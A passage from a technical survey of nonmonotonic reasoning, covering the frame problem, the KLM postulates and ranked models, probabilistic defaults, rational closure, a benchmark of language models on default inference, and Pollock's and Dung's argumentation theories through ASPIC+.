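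The preference for late change fails when we reason backward from an outcome. Baker and Ginsberg illustrated this in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) with a "murder mystery" adapted from Henry Kautz. Fred is alive, someone fires the gun and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. We aren't told whether the gun was loaded, but we should conclude that it was. A preference for late change puts the death in the waiting period, where it has no cause. A preference for early change would put the death at the shooting, but we still couldn't conclude that the gun was loaded, because Fred could have died abnormally from a shot with an empty gun.

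Another repair is to minimize causes instead of abnormalities. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, wrote axioms for the causal connections between actions and changes, which made simple forms of circumscription sufficient. The axioms state that loading causes the gun to be loaded, that shooting causes Fred not to be alive, and that nothing changes without a cause. Waiting causes nothing, so the gun stays loaded. The method also gives the right answer in the murder mystery, because a loaded gun is the only explanation that requires no new causal law.

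This approach requires someone to supply the causal laws, and indirect effects are hard to cover. Suppose we define "dead" as "not alive". We would like to infer that shooting causes Fred to be dead, but Baker and Ginsberg found that minimizing causes also allows a model in which loading the gun causes his death. In 1989 they judged that none of the suggested fixes was completely satisfactory.

Their own proposal treats an abnormality as belonging to a state of affairs, regardless of how that state came about. They require every combination of facts to occur in some situation, including one where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting is abnormal in that state, whether or not the state occurs in the story. A model in which waiting unloads the gun therefore has this abnormality plus another, so it is no longer minimal. However, the user must list the facts that completely describe a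 state.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, went back to deduction. For each fact, a successor state axiom gives the exact conditions under which it holds after an action. If we include an action of unloading, the axioms for our example are:

- The gun is loaded after action a if and only if a is loading, or the gun was loaded before and a is not unloading.
- Fred is alive after action a if and only if he was alive before and it is not the case that a is shooting and the gun was loaded.

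Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so we can prove that the gun stays loaded and that Fred dies. We can also prove that the gun in the murder mystery was loaded. This approach needs one axiom for each fact, while the old approach could need one for every pair of a fact and an action.

The author now makes the default assumption when writing the axioms. "If and only if" is justified only if the author has thought of every action that can load or unload a gun. If we later learn that dropping the gun also unloads it, we have to rewrite the axiom, because adding the new fact would contradict it. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, list the absence of hidden outside events among the limits of this version of the situation calculus. It therefore cannot represent an unseen person emptying the gun during the wait. Thielscher (1999) observes in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*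 that the axioms solve only the problem of representation. A program may still have to work out, action by action, that each unaffected fact persists.

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, showed that if actions have no indirect effects, circumscribing a plain list of effects under a suitable order of priorities produces exactly Reiter's axioms. With indirect effects, the shooting problem's ambiguity can return. In McIlraith's example, water enters a tank if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply are working normally. When someone turns the pump on, minimizing change allows one model in which water flows, another in which the power supply has failed, and a third in which the pump has failed. McIlraith recovered the expected answer by reading "if" as running from cause to effect, so that the rule could explain a flow of water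 but not a broken pump. The method works for theories in which these dependencies never form a loop.

### Where the preference comes from

Hanks and McDermott argued more broadly that if someone must first work out which models are sensible and then find an axiom that selects them, "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around." The hope had been that one simple principle, independent of the subject, would minimize the right things.

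McCarthy read an earlier version of their work and was surprised that they drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. He thought ordinary circumscription might still work if the axioms treated causes as objects, and the causal repairs of the following year partly supported this view. The preference for late change can also be expressed in formal logic, and in *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (1986) McCarthy offered to write it as a second-order formula.

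But even when we can write a preference down, we still have to decide which one to write, and I think Hanks and McDermott were right about this. No rule about timing alone handles both stories, because the abnormality has to come late in the shooting story and early in the murder mystery. In both cases people rely on knowing that loaded guns kill and that waiting does nothing to a gun or to Fred. Even this depends on the details. Hanks and McDermott remarked that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

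## Postulates for default reasoning and their probabilistic reading

Default logic and circumscription each start from a mechanism, and we then have to work out which conclusions follow from it. Another approach is to start with the patterns of inference that any reasonable default reasoning should follow, and judge the mechanisms by those. Dov Gabbay took this approach in 1985, and Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) developed it in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*. They complained that researchers had described nonmonotonic reasoning almost entirely by its lack of monotonicity, and they looked for properties it should have.

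Their basic statement is A |~ B, read as "if A, normally B". This differs from "normally, either A is false or B is true". For example, birds normally fly, so a bird normally either isn't a penguin or flies, but penguins don't normally fly. As Kraus and colleagues point out, circumscription turns the two statements into logically equivalent sentences, penguin ∧ ¬ab → flies and ¬ab → (penguin → flies), so only added priorities can distinguish them.

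### The core rules

Kraus and colleagues settled on six rules, which they named system P. The examples for the last three are theirs.

- Reflexivity: A |~ A. If it is raining, then normally it is raining.
- Left logical equivalence: if A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C. What we expect if John and Cathy both come to a party, we also expect if Cathy and John both come.
- Right weakening: if A |~ B and C follows deductively from B, then A |~ C. If the racehorse Fireball normally wins on wet ground, then on wet ground Fireball normally finishes in the first three.
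- Cut: if A |~ B and A ∧ B |~ C, then A |~ C. We expect rain tonight, and if it rains, we expect Fireball to win tomorrow. So we expect Fireball to win.
- Cautious monotonicity: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A ∧ B |~ C. We expect rain tonight, and we expect Fireball to win tomorrow. So even if it rains, we expect Fireball to win.
- Or: if A |~ C and B |~ C, then A ∨ B |~ C. If John comes, the party is normally great, and the same goes for Cathy. So if at least one of them comes, we expect a great party.

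Cut and cautious monotonicity together mean that learning something we already expected leaves our other conclusions unchanged. With right weakening, the Or rule also lets us conclude that Boris's hair is blond or black, which cannot be derived in default logic.

The postulates don't include two familiar rules of deduction, transitivity and contraposition. With transitivity, we could infer that penguins normally fly, because penguins are birds and birds normally fly. Contraposition, which turns A |~ B into ¬B |~ ¬A, would restore monotonicity in three steps. If birds normally fly, then by contraposition, things that don't fly are normally not birds. Whatever isn't a bird isn't a penguin, so by right weakening, things that don't fly are normally not penguins. By contraposition again, penguins normally fly.

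Critics can object to some of the six as well. Cut lets us reuse a conclusion as if it were as secure as the premises, but one may think that confidence should drop with every step. The Or rule fails if we read A |~ C as "if A is all I know, I may suppose C". Knowing A may itself be a sign of something unusual, and so may knowing B, but knowing only that one of them is true may not be. Kraus and colleagues answer that this reading adds an unstated claim about knowledge, which we should state in the premise.

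They also recommended a stronger rule, rational monotonicity: if A |~ C, and A |~ ¬B does not hold, then A ∧ B |~ C. Under this rule, only news that we expected to be false can remove a conclusion. For example, if we expect a party to be great, but wouldn't if we heard that Peter was coming, then we should already expect Peter to stay away. This rule is more controversial than the others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a counterexample by Robert Stalnaker.

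Circumscription violates even a weaker version of it. Suppose we minimize "special" and hold "beautiful" fixed. Knowing nothing else about an object, we conclude that it isn't special. We lose that conclusion if we learn that the object is beautiful exactly when it is special, because a model in which it is both can't be compared with one in which it is neither. We also lose the conclusion if we learn that the object is exactly one of the two. One of these cases must hold, so we have a belief that we know we would give up if we learned which.

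### Makinson's example against default logic

Default logic violates cautious monotonicity, as David Makinson showed with a theory in which W is empty and there are two normal defaults:

: p / p

p ∨ q : ¬p / ¬p

The default that concludes ¬p requires p ∨ q, which we can derive only from p. But once we have p, ¬p is inconsistent with what we believe, so the default cannot apply. The only extension is therefore Cn({p}), and both p and p ∨ q are sceptical consequences.

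Now add p ∨ q to W. The default for ¬p can apply immediately, which creates another extension, Cn({¬p, q}). So p is no longer a sceptical consequence, even though we added only something we had already concluded. A program that stored p ∨ q to avoid deriving it again would then answer a question about p differently.

Researchers still use cautious monotonicity to evaluate consequence relations. *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026), which is about inference to explanations, compares five such relations and finds that only one satisfies the rule. In its counterexample, "allergies" and "strep throat" both follow from the same information, but "allergies" no longer follows once "strep throat" becomes a premise. This may be the right behavior for explanations, because if a patient has strep throat, there is less left for allergies to explain.

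### Preferential and ranked models

A preferential model consists of possible states and an ordering that makes some states more normal than others. A |~ B holds in the model if B is true in all the most normal states where A is true. Circumscription is a special case, in which a more normal state has fewer abnormal things. The ordering must also be smooth, meaning that any state where A is true is either one of the most normal such states or less normal than one of them. Finite models always meet this condition.

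We can check cautious monotonicity directly. Suppose B and C are true in all the most normal A-states, and let s be a most normal state where A and B are true. If s were not a most normal A-state, some most normal A-state would be more normal than s. But B is true in that state, so s would not be a most normal state where A and B are true. Hence s is a most normal A-state, and C is true in it.

Kraus and colleagues proved that a consequence relation obeys the six core rules if and only if some preferential model defines it.

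Rational monotonicity can fail in a preferential model because two states may not be comparable. *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor 1992) gives an abstract example, due to Makinson, that we can restate with three neighbors. Either Ann, Bob or Carl has fed the cat. It is more normal for Bob to do it than for Carl, and Ann isn't comparable with either of them. In the most normal states, Ann or Bob fed the cat, so we conclude that it wasn't Carl, but not that it was Bob. If we then learn that it wasn't Bob, Ann and Carl remain. Neither is more normal than the other, so we can no longer rule out Carl.

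A ranked model prevents this by assigning every state a level of normality. If Bob's level is more normal than Carl's, then Ann's must be more normal than Carl's or less normal than Bob's. If Ann's is more normal than Carl's, we still rule out Carl. If Ann's is less normal than Bob's, we had expected Bob, so the news was a surprise. Lehmann and Magidor proved that a relation obeys the core rules and rational monotonicity if and only if some ranked model defines it.

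Here is a ranked model for birds and penguins, with "penguins are birds" treated as a default like the others.

| Level | States |
|---|---|
| 0 (most normal) | flying birds that aren't penguins; things that are neither birds nor penguins |
| 1 | flightless birds, whether penguins or not |
| 2 | flying penguins; penguins that aren't birds |

The most normal birds are on level 0, where all birds fly. The most normal penguins are on level 1, where none do.

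### Defaults as high probabilities

Ernest Adams reached the same core rules from probability in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1975), and Judea Pearl later applied his account to artificial intelligence. On their reading, a set of defaults entails A |~ B if we can bring P(B | A) as close to 1 as we like by making the conditional probabilities of the premises high enough. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that whenever each premise has a probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − ε. (The definition considers only distributions in which the "if" part of each default has a positive probability.)

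Choosing a fixed threshold, such as one half, breaks Cut, although it might seem simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a population in which 3/4 of the Pennsylvania Dutch are native speakers of German, and 2/3 of those speakers were born in Germany. Both proportions are above one half, but they guarantee only that at least 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the Pennsylvania Dutch were born in Germany. If none of the non-native speakers were born there, the proportion is exactly one half, and the conclusion fails the threshold.

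Adams also worked out how much probability an inference can lose. Let the uncertainty of A |~ B be 1 − P(B | A), and say that a case breaks the default if A is true in it and B is false. Take premises Aᵢ |~ Bᵢ with uncertainties uᵢ. Let N be the probability that at least one Aᵢ is true, and F the probability that at least one premise is broken. Then

F ≤ Σ P(Aᵢ ∧ ¬Bᵢ) = Σ uᵢ P(Aᵢ) ≤ N Σ uᵢ.

The left-hand inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The right-hand one holds because no P(Aᵢ) is greater than N. Dividing by N, we get F/N ≤ Σ uᵢ.

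In Cut, cautious monotonicity and Or, any case that breaks the conclusion also breaks a premise. And if at least one premise applies to a case and none is broken, the conclusion applies to that case and is true of it. So the conclusion is broken with probability f ≤ F, and it applies and holds with probability s ≥ N − F. Its uncertainty is therefore

f / (f + s) ≤ F / N ≤ Σ uᵢ.

The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The other three core rules add no uncertainty. Adams's theorem extends the bound to longer derivations, with each premise's uncertainty included only once in the sum, however often the derivation uses that premise.

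If the chance of rain is 95 percent and Fireball has a 90 percent chance of winning if it rains, then Fireball's chance of winning is at least 1 − (0.05 + 0.10) = 85 percent. Ten premises, each with a probability of 99 percent, guarantee that the conclusion has a probability of at least 90 percent. With a hundred such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, a difficulty that returns in the lottery paradox. Confidence can therefore drop along a chain of reasoning, as in the objection to Cut, but the bound limits how far.

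The bound also explains why the core rules are sound on Adams's reading. If a conclusion depends on n premises, keeping each premise's uncertainty below ε/n keeps the conclusion's uncertainty below ε.

The core rules yield every conclusion that follows, at least for a finite and probabilistically consistent set of defaults. Lehmann and Magidor show that if the rules don't yield a conclusion, some ranked model satisfies the premises but not the conclusion. They turn this model into a probability distribution by giving each level ε times the total probability of the level before it and dividing each level's probability equally among its states. For the penguin model, which has eight states, this gives the following probabilities.

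| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| A bird flies | 0.971 | 0.997 |
| A penguin doesn't fly | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| A flightless bird is a penguin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two defaults approach 1 as ε shrinks, while "flightless birds are penguins" stays at one half.

We can't push the probabilities of real defaults toward 1. In the earlier aviary example, 90 percent of the birds fly, so a conclusion drawn from several equally reliable defaults could be much less probable than 90 percent. A fixed threshold of one half works if every state is more probable than all the less normal states combined, but few populations meet this condition.

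### Ranking the penguin defaults

The core rules are too weak for everyday use. They don't let us conclude that green birds fly from "birds fly" alone, because green birds are exceptional in some preferential models. Adding rational monotonicity doesn't solve this. It lets us draw the conclusion unless birds are normally not green, but in some ranked models birds are normally not green. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the defaults that hold in every ranked model of a given set of defaults are exactly those that the core rules already let us derive from that set.

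Their solution, rational closure, is to choose a single ranked model, the one that makes everything as normal as the defaults allow. Pearl arrived at an equivalent method, System Z, in 1990. It ranks the defaults by testing them for consistency. For Tweety, the defaults are:

1. Birds fly.
2. Penguins are birds.
3. Penguins don't fly.

If all three defaults were strict rules, a penguin would have to both fly and not fly. There could then be no penguins, so both defaults about penguins count as exceptional. Birds could still exist, so "birds fly" gets rank 0. Without that default, the other two are consistent with there being a penguin, so both get rank 1.

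A state that breaks no default goes on level 0. Any other state goes one level above the highest-ranked default it breaks, which produces the table of levels given earlier. We may conclude A |~ B if some state with A and B is on a lower, more normal level than every state with A and ¬B. A flightless penguin breaks only "birds fly" and is on level 1, while a flying penguin breaks "penguins don't fly" and is on level 2, so we conclude that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly.

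In default logic and circumscription, someone had to write in the exception for penguins. Here the consistency tests produce the preference for the narrower class. It also follows that green birds fly and black penguins don't, because the defaults don't mention color. For n defaults, the method needs at most on the order of n² consistency tests in propositional logic. Researchers still build on it, as in *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026).

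### The drowning problem

If we add a fourth default, "birds have wings", it gets rank 0, like "birds fly". A penguin that has wings but doesn't fly breaks only "birds fly" and is on level 1. A penguin that also lacks wings breaks both defaults, but because both have rank 0, it is on level 1 too. We therefore can't conclude that penguins have wings. This is the drowning problem, in which a class that is exceptional in one respect loses all the other default properties of the wider class. Default logic doesn't have this problem, because the default about wings still applies to a penguin.

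Lehmann and Magidor knew of the problem and defended the result. In their example, most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure gives no conclusion about his hair. They argued that if most short Swedes turn out to be blond, we can add a default that says so. But if the system had presumed that Jon was blond, and we then found that only half of short Swedes are, no default we could add would correctly cancel the presumption.

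This is a good argument about maintaining a database, but it means that whoever writes the defaults must state separately that penguins have wings, feathers and beaks, and do the same for every other exceptional class. Lehmann's lexicographic closure (1995) avoids this by counting broken defaults of the same rank. It concludes that penguins have wings because a wingless penguin breaks two defaults, one more than a winged penguin does. But counting can also settle questions we might prefer to leave open. Suppose we expect Anne, Phil and Frank at a party, and then hear that either Anne and Phil are both staying away or Frank is. Lexicographic closure concludes that Frank is staying away, because that breaks only one default.

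Robert Koons has suggested that causal connections should determine which properties an exceptional class inherits. Strong forelimb muscles are causally connected to flight, so we shouldn't presume that penguins have them, but penguins can still inherit properties unrelated to flight. This distinction can't be captured by any ranking of the defaults based on consistency alone.

### Tests on people and language models

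Lehmann and Magidor admitted that they didn't know how people would reason about Jon. Elio and Pelletier ran experiments on such questions in the 1990s. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) reports that people often resist applying a default to an individual known to violate another one. This roughly matches rational closure, although Pelletier and Elio argued that people also consider how the exception might be explained. The finding is relevant to the drowning problem, but doesn't show whether people obey Cut or cautious monotonicity.

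Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the Tweety and Nixon examples. They wrote one question for each pattern by hand and produced 19 more with the help of a language model, checking each one. They also made versions with invented words, such as "zarpies live in the ocean", to see whether the models relied on facts they had learned. Each model had to answer yes or no, and they scored the answers against expert judgments in the literature.

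On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. Ten models scored below 60 percent. Prompting the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among models that scored above 75 percent without it, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, though one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. In their written reasoning, models sometimes treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly" or required deductive proof.

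A further comparison casts doubt on the high scores. In the simplest pattern, a default and a fact about an individual lead to a conclusion. On average, the models correctly said that this conclusion follows defeasibly 80.5 percent of the time. When asked whether it follows deductively, they correctly said no only 25 percent of the time. When the researchers put "all" in front of the default, which made the conclusion follow deductively, the models correctly said yes 75 percent of the time. They therefore said yes at nearly the same rate to all three questions, as we would expect if many of them ignored the difference between a default and a strict rule.

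The benchmark also assumes an answer to the drowning problem. Given that dogs are hairy and have four legs, it counts "Fido is hairy" as the right conclusion about a three-legged dog, whereas rational closure gives no answer. In another pattern, the conclusion that Mary isn't an adult is drawn from the premises that adults have driving licenses and she has none. This is a form of contraposition and doesn't follow from the core rules. A high score therefore shows agreement with experts about single inferences. Testing cautious monotonicity would require asking a model about three linked defaults and checking whether its answers are consistent with each other. The models in this study all date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

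## Arguments, defeaters and argumentation frameworks

The core rules of system P relate premises to conclusions without describing the steps between them. John Pollock, working from the theory of knowledge, made those steps central. In his account, a reasoner builds arguments, some of which count against others, and a conclusion is warranted if an argument for it survives all the counter-arguments.

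In Pollock's theory, arguments are built from two kinds of reason. A conclusive reason logically entails its conclusion, while a prima facie reason only creates a presumption in its favor. Only prima facie reasons can be defeated, because nobody can rationally accept the premises of a valid deduction and deny its conclusion.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes two ways to defeat a prima facie reason P for a conclusion Q. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to deny that P would be true only if Q were true.

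If a vase looks red to us, we have a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. If Suzy says that it looks blue to her, we have a rebutting defeater. If we learn instead that the vase is under a red lamp, which can make things look red when they aren't, we have an undercutting defeater. Pollock (2001) points out in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* that red things look red in red light too, so the lamp gives us no reason to think that the vase isn't red.

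Suppose a cupboard holds 100 vases, 30 of them red, and someone takes one out at random. In white light only the red vases look red, so if this one looks red, it is red. Under a lamp that makes all 100 look red, the probability that it is red is 30 percent, the same as before anyone looked. The lamp removes the support we gained by looking, but it is not evidence that the vase is some other color. Suzy's report, taken alone, would push the probability below 30 percent.

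Accounts that recognize only contradictions between conclusions have trouble explaining why a red lamp undermines the inference from a vase's looking red to its being red. "The vase is red" and "the lamp is red" are consistent, so there is no conflict to block the inference. Adding a rule that things under red lamps aren't red would create a conflict, but that rule is false. The earlier example of Jon, the short Swede, presents the same difficulty, since we may have to stop presuming that he is blond without starting to presume that he isn't.

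The normal default "looks-red(x) : red(x) / red(x)" is blocked only if we can show that x isn't red, so it can't express the undercutter that x is under a red lamp. Default logic can express this if we add "x is not under a red lamp" to the justifications, but then the default is no longer normal, and an extension is no longer guaranteed to exist. In circumscription, we can add an axiom that makes anything under a red lamp abnormal, much as McCarthy did for penguins.

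Some researchers prefer to keep every step deductive because classical logic is well understood. They add a premise such as "the lighting is normal", which information about the lamp then contradicts. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, find this unnatural because everything we know about Nixon, including the defaults, can be true together, so a reasoner need not reject any of it. They also cite critics who think that the "if" of classical logic is too strong to express a default.

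Pollock also disagreed with Reiter about what the rules are. In default logic, "birds fly" can itself be a rule. Pollock treated "most birds fly" as a premise. The rule he applied to it was the statistical syllogism, a general pattern of reasoning from what holds of most things of a kind to a single case. Perception has its own pattern, which he thought we could not learn from experience, because finding out how often red-looking things are red would require looking at them, and so would already rely on that pattern.

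### Justification and warrant

For Pollock, a belief is justified if the reasoner has an argument for it that is undefeated among the arguments found so far. It is warranted if it would still be justified once the reasoner had completed all possible relevant reasoning. Pollock called warrant "justification in the limit".

The distinction between justification and warrant also applies to conclusions that we withdraw without learning any new fact. Someone who has considered only how common primes are may be justified in believing that infinitely many pairs of neighboring numbers are both prime. But the belief was never warranted, because they could have rejected it from the start by considering that every second number is even.

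With fixed premises, a conclusion's warrant doesn't change, but the conclusion can gain or lose justification as the reasoner finds more arguments. A reasoner generally can't tell when its search for arguments is complete, so it has to act on the conclusions that are currently justified. Pollock's program OSCAR works this way, recomputing which of its conclusions are undefeated as it reasons. Both warrant and justification require a way to decide which arguments in a given set are undefeated.

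### Dung's abstract frameworks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, showed that we can decide this without knowing what the arguments say. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. For a set S of arguments:

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
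- S defends an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, a member of S attacks the attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is preferred if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is stable if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside S.
- S is grounded if it is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. In a finite framework, we can find it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding every argument that the current set defends.

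Dung calls the grounded, preferred and stable sets "extensions". Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Every stable extension is preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension.

### A chain of three arguments

Consider three arguments about the vase:

- A: The vase looks red, so it is red.
- B: The label on the lamp says "red light", so the lamp gives red light, and looking red is no guide to the vase's color.
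- C: The label belonged to an old bulb that someone has replaced, so it is no guide to the light.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. There are eight possible sets of these arguments. The three that contain B together with A or C are not conflict-free. Of the other five, {A} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks B, and {B} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks C. The admissible sets are therefore the empty set, {C} and {A, C}. The largest, {A, C}, is the only preferred set. It is also stable, because the only argument outside it is B, which C attacks.

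To find the grounded set, we start with the empty set, which defends only C, because nothing attacks C. The set {C} also defends A, because C attacks B, A's only attacker. C therefore restores A, which B had defeated. The set {A, C} defends no other arguments, so it is the grounded set.

If we find an argument D that attacks C, the grounded set becomes {B, D} and no longer contains A. Someone who discovers the four arguments one at a time will believe that the vase is red, give up the belief, return to it and give it up again.

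Dung proved that if a framework has no infinite sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before, its grounded set is also its only preferred set and its only stable set. A finite framework meets this condition exactly when it has no cycles of attack.

In Dung's theory, C restores A completely, as if nobody had raised B. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks* proposes alternatives in which an attack weakens its target without ruling it out, and the number of attackers matters. Complete restoration seems right if we know someone has changed the bulb, but less so if we only suspect it.

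### Cycles of attack

The two arguments about Nixon attack each other. Each defends itself, so there are two preferred sets, each containing one argument, and both are stable. The grounded set is empty. As with Reiter's extensions, a credulous reasoner can accept either conclusion, and a sceptical one accepts neither.

A cycle of three attacks behaves differently, as in Prakken and Horty's example of three witnesses. Albert says that Bob is unreliable, Bob says the same about Carole, and Carole says it about Albert. Any set of two or three witnesses contains a conflict, and a witness alone is undefended because none of them attacks their own accuser. Only the empty set is therefore admissible, which makes it both grounded and preferred. No set is stable, because the empty set attacks nobody and each witness alone attacks only one of the other two.

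| Framework | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks B, B attacks A | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| A and B attack each other | empty | {A} and {B} | {A} and {B} |
| A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks A | empty | empty | none |
| A attacks itself | empty | empty | none |

An argument can attack itself by undermining one of its own steps. In Pollock's example, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, so we infer that it is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If the elephant is pink, we shouldn't trust Robert, so we have no reason to think that it is pink. Pollock objected that an argument like this leaves a framework without a stable set, even if all the other arguments are about something else.

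Dung argued that a body of knowledge can lack a stable set without containing a mistake, although many researchers thought otherwise. In his example, five people want to pair off. Two of them love each other, and the other three form a love triangle. The triangle rules out a stable set, but there is nothing wrong with the description, and the only preferred set correctly pairs the two who love each other.

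Preferred sets treat odd and even cycles differently. Suppose Albert also says that a suspect hit the victim, and another witness, Donald, says that the suspect didn't. If Albert and Bob call each other unreliable, some preferred sets include Albert's account of the assault and others include Donald's, so a sceptic believes neither. If Albert instead belongs to the cycle of three, the only preferred set contains Donald's account alone, and the sceptic believes Donald. Pollock found this counterintuitive and revised his theory again in 2009. Trevor Bench-Capon has defended the difference, arguing that odd cycles are paradoxes and even cycles are dilemmas. The grounded set contains neither account in either case. This seems safer, because whether Donald is right doesn't depend on how many witnesses are quarrelling.

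### Earlier systems as special cases

Dung showed that several existing systems fit this scheme and differ mainly in how they build arguments. For default logic, an argument is a conclusion together with the justifications of the defaults used to derive it. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's justifications. This covers undercutting as well as rebutting, because a default's justification can differ from its conclusion. The stable sets then correspond exactly to Reiter's extensions.

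The default ": p / ¬p" produces an argument that attacks itself, because its conclusion, ¬p, contradicts its justification, p. Adding this default to the first Tweety theory left it without an extension. But nothing attacks the argument that Tweety flies, so that argument belongs to the grounded set and to every preferred set. Dung argued that preferred sets therefore capture the meaning of a default better than Reiter's extensions do. However, answer set programmers exclude timetables with clashes by ensuring that no stable model corresponds to them, and this technique wouldn't work with preferred sets.

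Logic programs translate in a similar way. With the rule "flies ← bird, not abnormal", the argument that Tweety flies relies on "not abnormal", so any argument for "abnormal" attacks it. Stable sets correspond to stable models. The grounded set corresponds to the well-founded model, a more cautious alternative that can leave some statements undecided. We can also translate in the other direction, with a program of two rules and a list of attacks:

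accepted(x) ← not defeated(x)

defeated(x) ← attacks(y, x), accepted(y)

The stable models of this program give the stable sets of the framework, so an answer set solver can find them.

Pollock's 1987 system evaluates arguments in levels. Every argument is in at level 0, and an argument is in at the next level if no argument that is in at the current level attacks it. An argument is ultimately undefeated if it is in at every level from some point on. For the vase, the levels are {A, B, C}, {C}, and then {A, C} from there on, so A and C are ultimately undefeated. For the three witnesses, the levels alternate between all three and none, so none is ultimately undefeated.

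Dung showed why these results match the grounded sets. Two levels up from a set S, an argument is in exactly when S attacks all its attackers, which means that S defends it. The ultimately undefeated arguments therefore form the grounded set, provided that no argument has infinitely many attackers.

Dung left out a further clause of Pollock's definition that excluded self-defeating arguments from the start. That clause gives the wrong result for Robert's elephant. It removes the argument that Robert is unreliable, so nothing attacks the shorter argument that the elephant is pink. Pollock changed his theory in 1994, mainly to handle such cases better. The new version no longer accepts that the elephant is pink, and it turned out to be equivalent to Dung's preferred sets.

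### ASPIC+ and the structure of arguments

Dung's definitions tell us which arguments to accept once we know the attacks, but not what an argument consists of or when one attacks another. Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, supply these parts. ASPIC+ grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Its users choose a logical language, strict rules (written →), defeasible rules (written ⇒), and premises, some certain and some open to challenge. Arguments are trees that apply these rules to the premises. There are three kinds of attack:

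- Undermining contradicts a premise that is open to challenge.
- Rebutting contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule.
- Undercutting concludes that a defeasible rule doesn't apply.

To allow undercutting, users give each defeasible rule a name. If d is the name of the rule "looks red ⇒ red", the undercutter is "red lamp ⇒ ¬d", where ¬d means that d doesn't apply. The undercutter then contradicts the claim that d applies, but leaves the color of the vase open.

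In an example adapted from Modgil and Prakken, we saw a robbery suspect in Holland Park this morning, so he was in the park, and therefore in London. Jan says that he met the suspect in Amsterdam at about the same time. Jan's testimony attacks the conclusion we drew from what we saw, that the suspect was in the park, but it can't attack the deductive step from Holland Park to London. Our conclusion attacks Jan's claim in return. We then learn that Jan is the suspect's friend and has a reason to lie. This undercuts the inference from Jan's testimony, so the grounded set includes the argument that the suspect was in London.

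Users can also rank arguments by strength. A rebutting or undermining attack then fails if its target is stronger, but an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of strength. The successful attacks then determine, under Dung's definitions, which arguments to accept.

### When acceptable arguments have unacceptable conclusions

A conflict-free set of arguments can still have conclusions that can't all be true. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, proposed three requirements to prevent this:

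- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include both a sentence and its negation.
- Closure: if the strict rules lead from accepted conclusions to a further one, we accept that one too.
- Indirect consistency: applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions never produces a contradiction.

Their main example concerns John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring but often stays out late with his friends. The rules give two lines of argument:

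ring ⇒ married → has a wife

out late ⇒ bachelor → has no wife

"Has a wife" and "has no wife" contradict each other, so the two complete arguments attack each other. But nothing attacks the shorter arguments for "married" and "bachelor", because neither conclusion is the negation of the other. The conclusions of the grounded set therefore include that John is married and that he is a bachelor, but not whether he has a wife. These conclusions meet the requirement of direct consistency but violate the other two, because applying the strict rules to them produces a contradiction.

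Caminada and Amgoud found this result in an early version of ASPIC and in Donald Nute's defeasible logic. Two other systems handled the John example correctly but failed on more complicated ones, such as one in which two conclusions together contradict a known fact, though neither does alone.

The first part of the repair adds the transposition of every strict rule. "Bachelor → has no wife" becomes "has a wife → not a bachelor", and "married → has a wife" becomes "has no wife → not married", with the original rules kept alongside. This doesn't repeat the problem that contraposition caused for penguins, because only strict rules are transposed. The argument from the ring can now be extended to "not a bachelor", which attacks the claim that John is a bachelor. The argument from his late nights can likewise be extended to attack the claim that he is married. The grounded set then contains neither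 claim.

Some preferred sets still contain both "married" and "bachelor" if arguments may attack the conclusions of strict rules. "Bachelor" can then attack "not a bachelor", and "married" can attack "not married", so the two claims together can defend themselves. The second part of the repair forbids such attacks. This leaves one preferred set in which John is married and another in which he is a bachelor, as in the Nixon diamond.

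ASPIC+ includes this restriction. Modgil and Prakken report that the framework meets all three requirements if the strict rules include their transpositions, the premises treated as certain are consistent with the strict rules, and any ranking of arguments satisfies some reasonable conditions.

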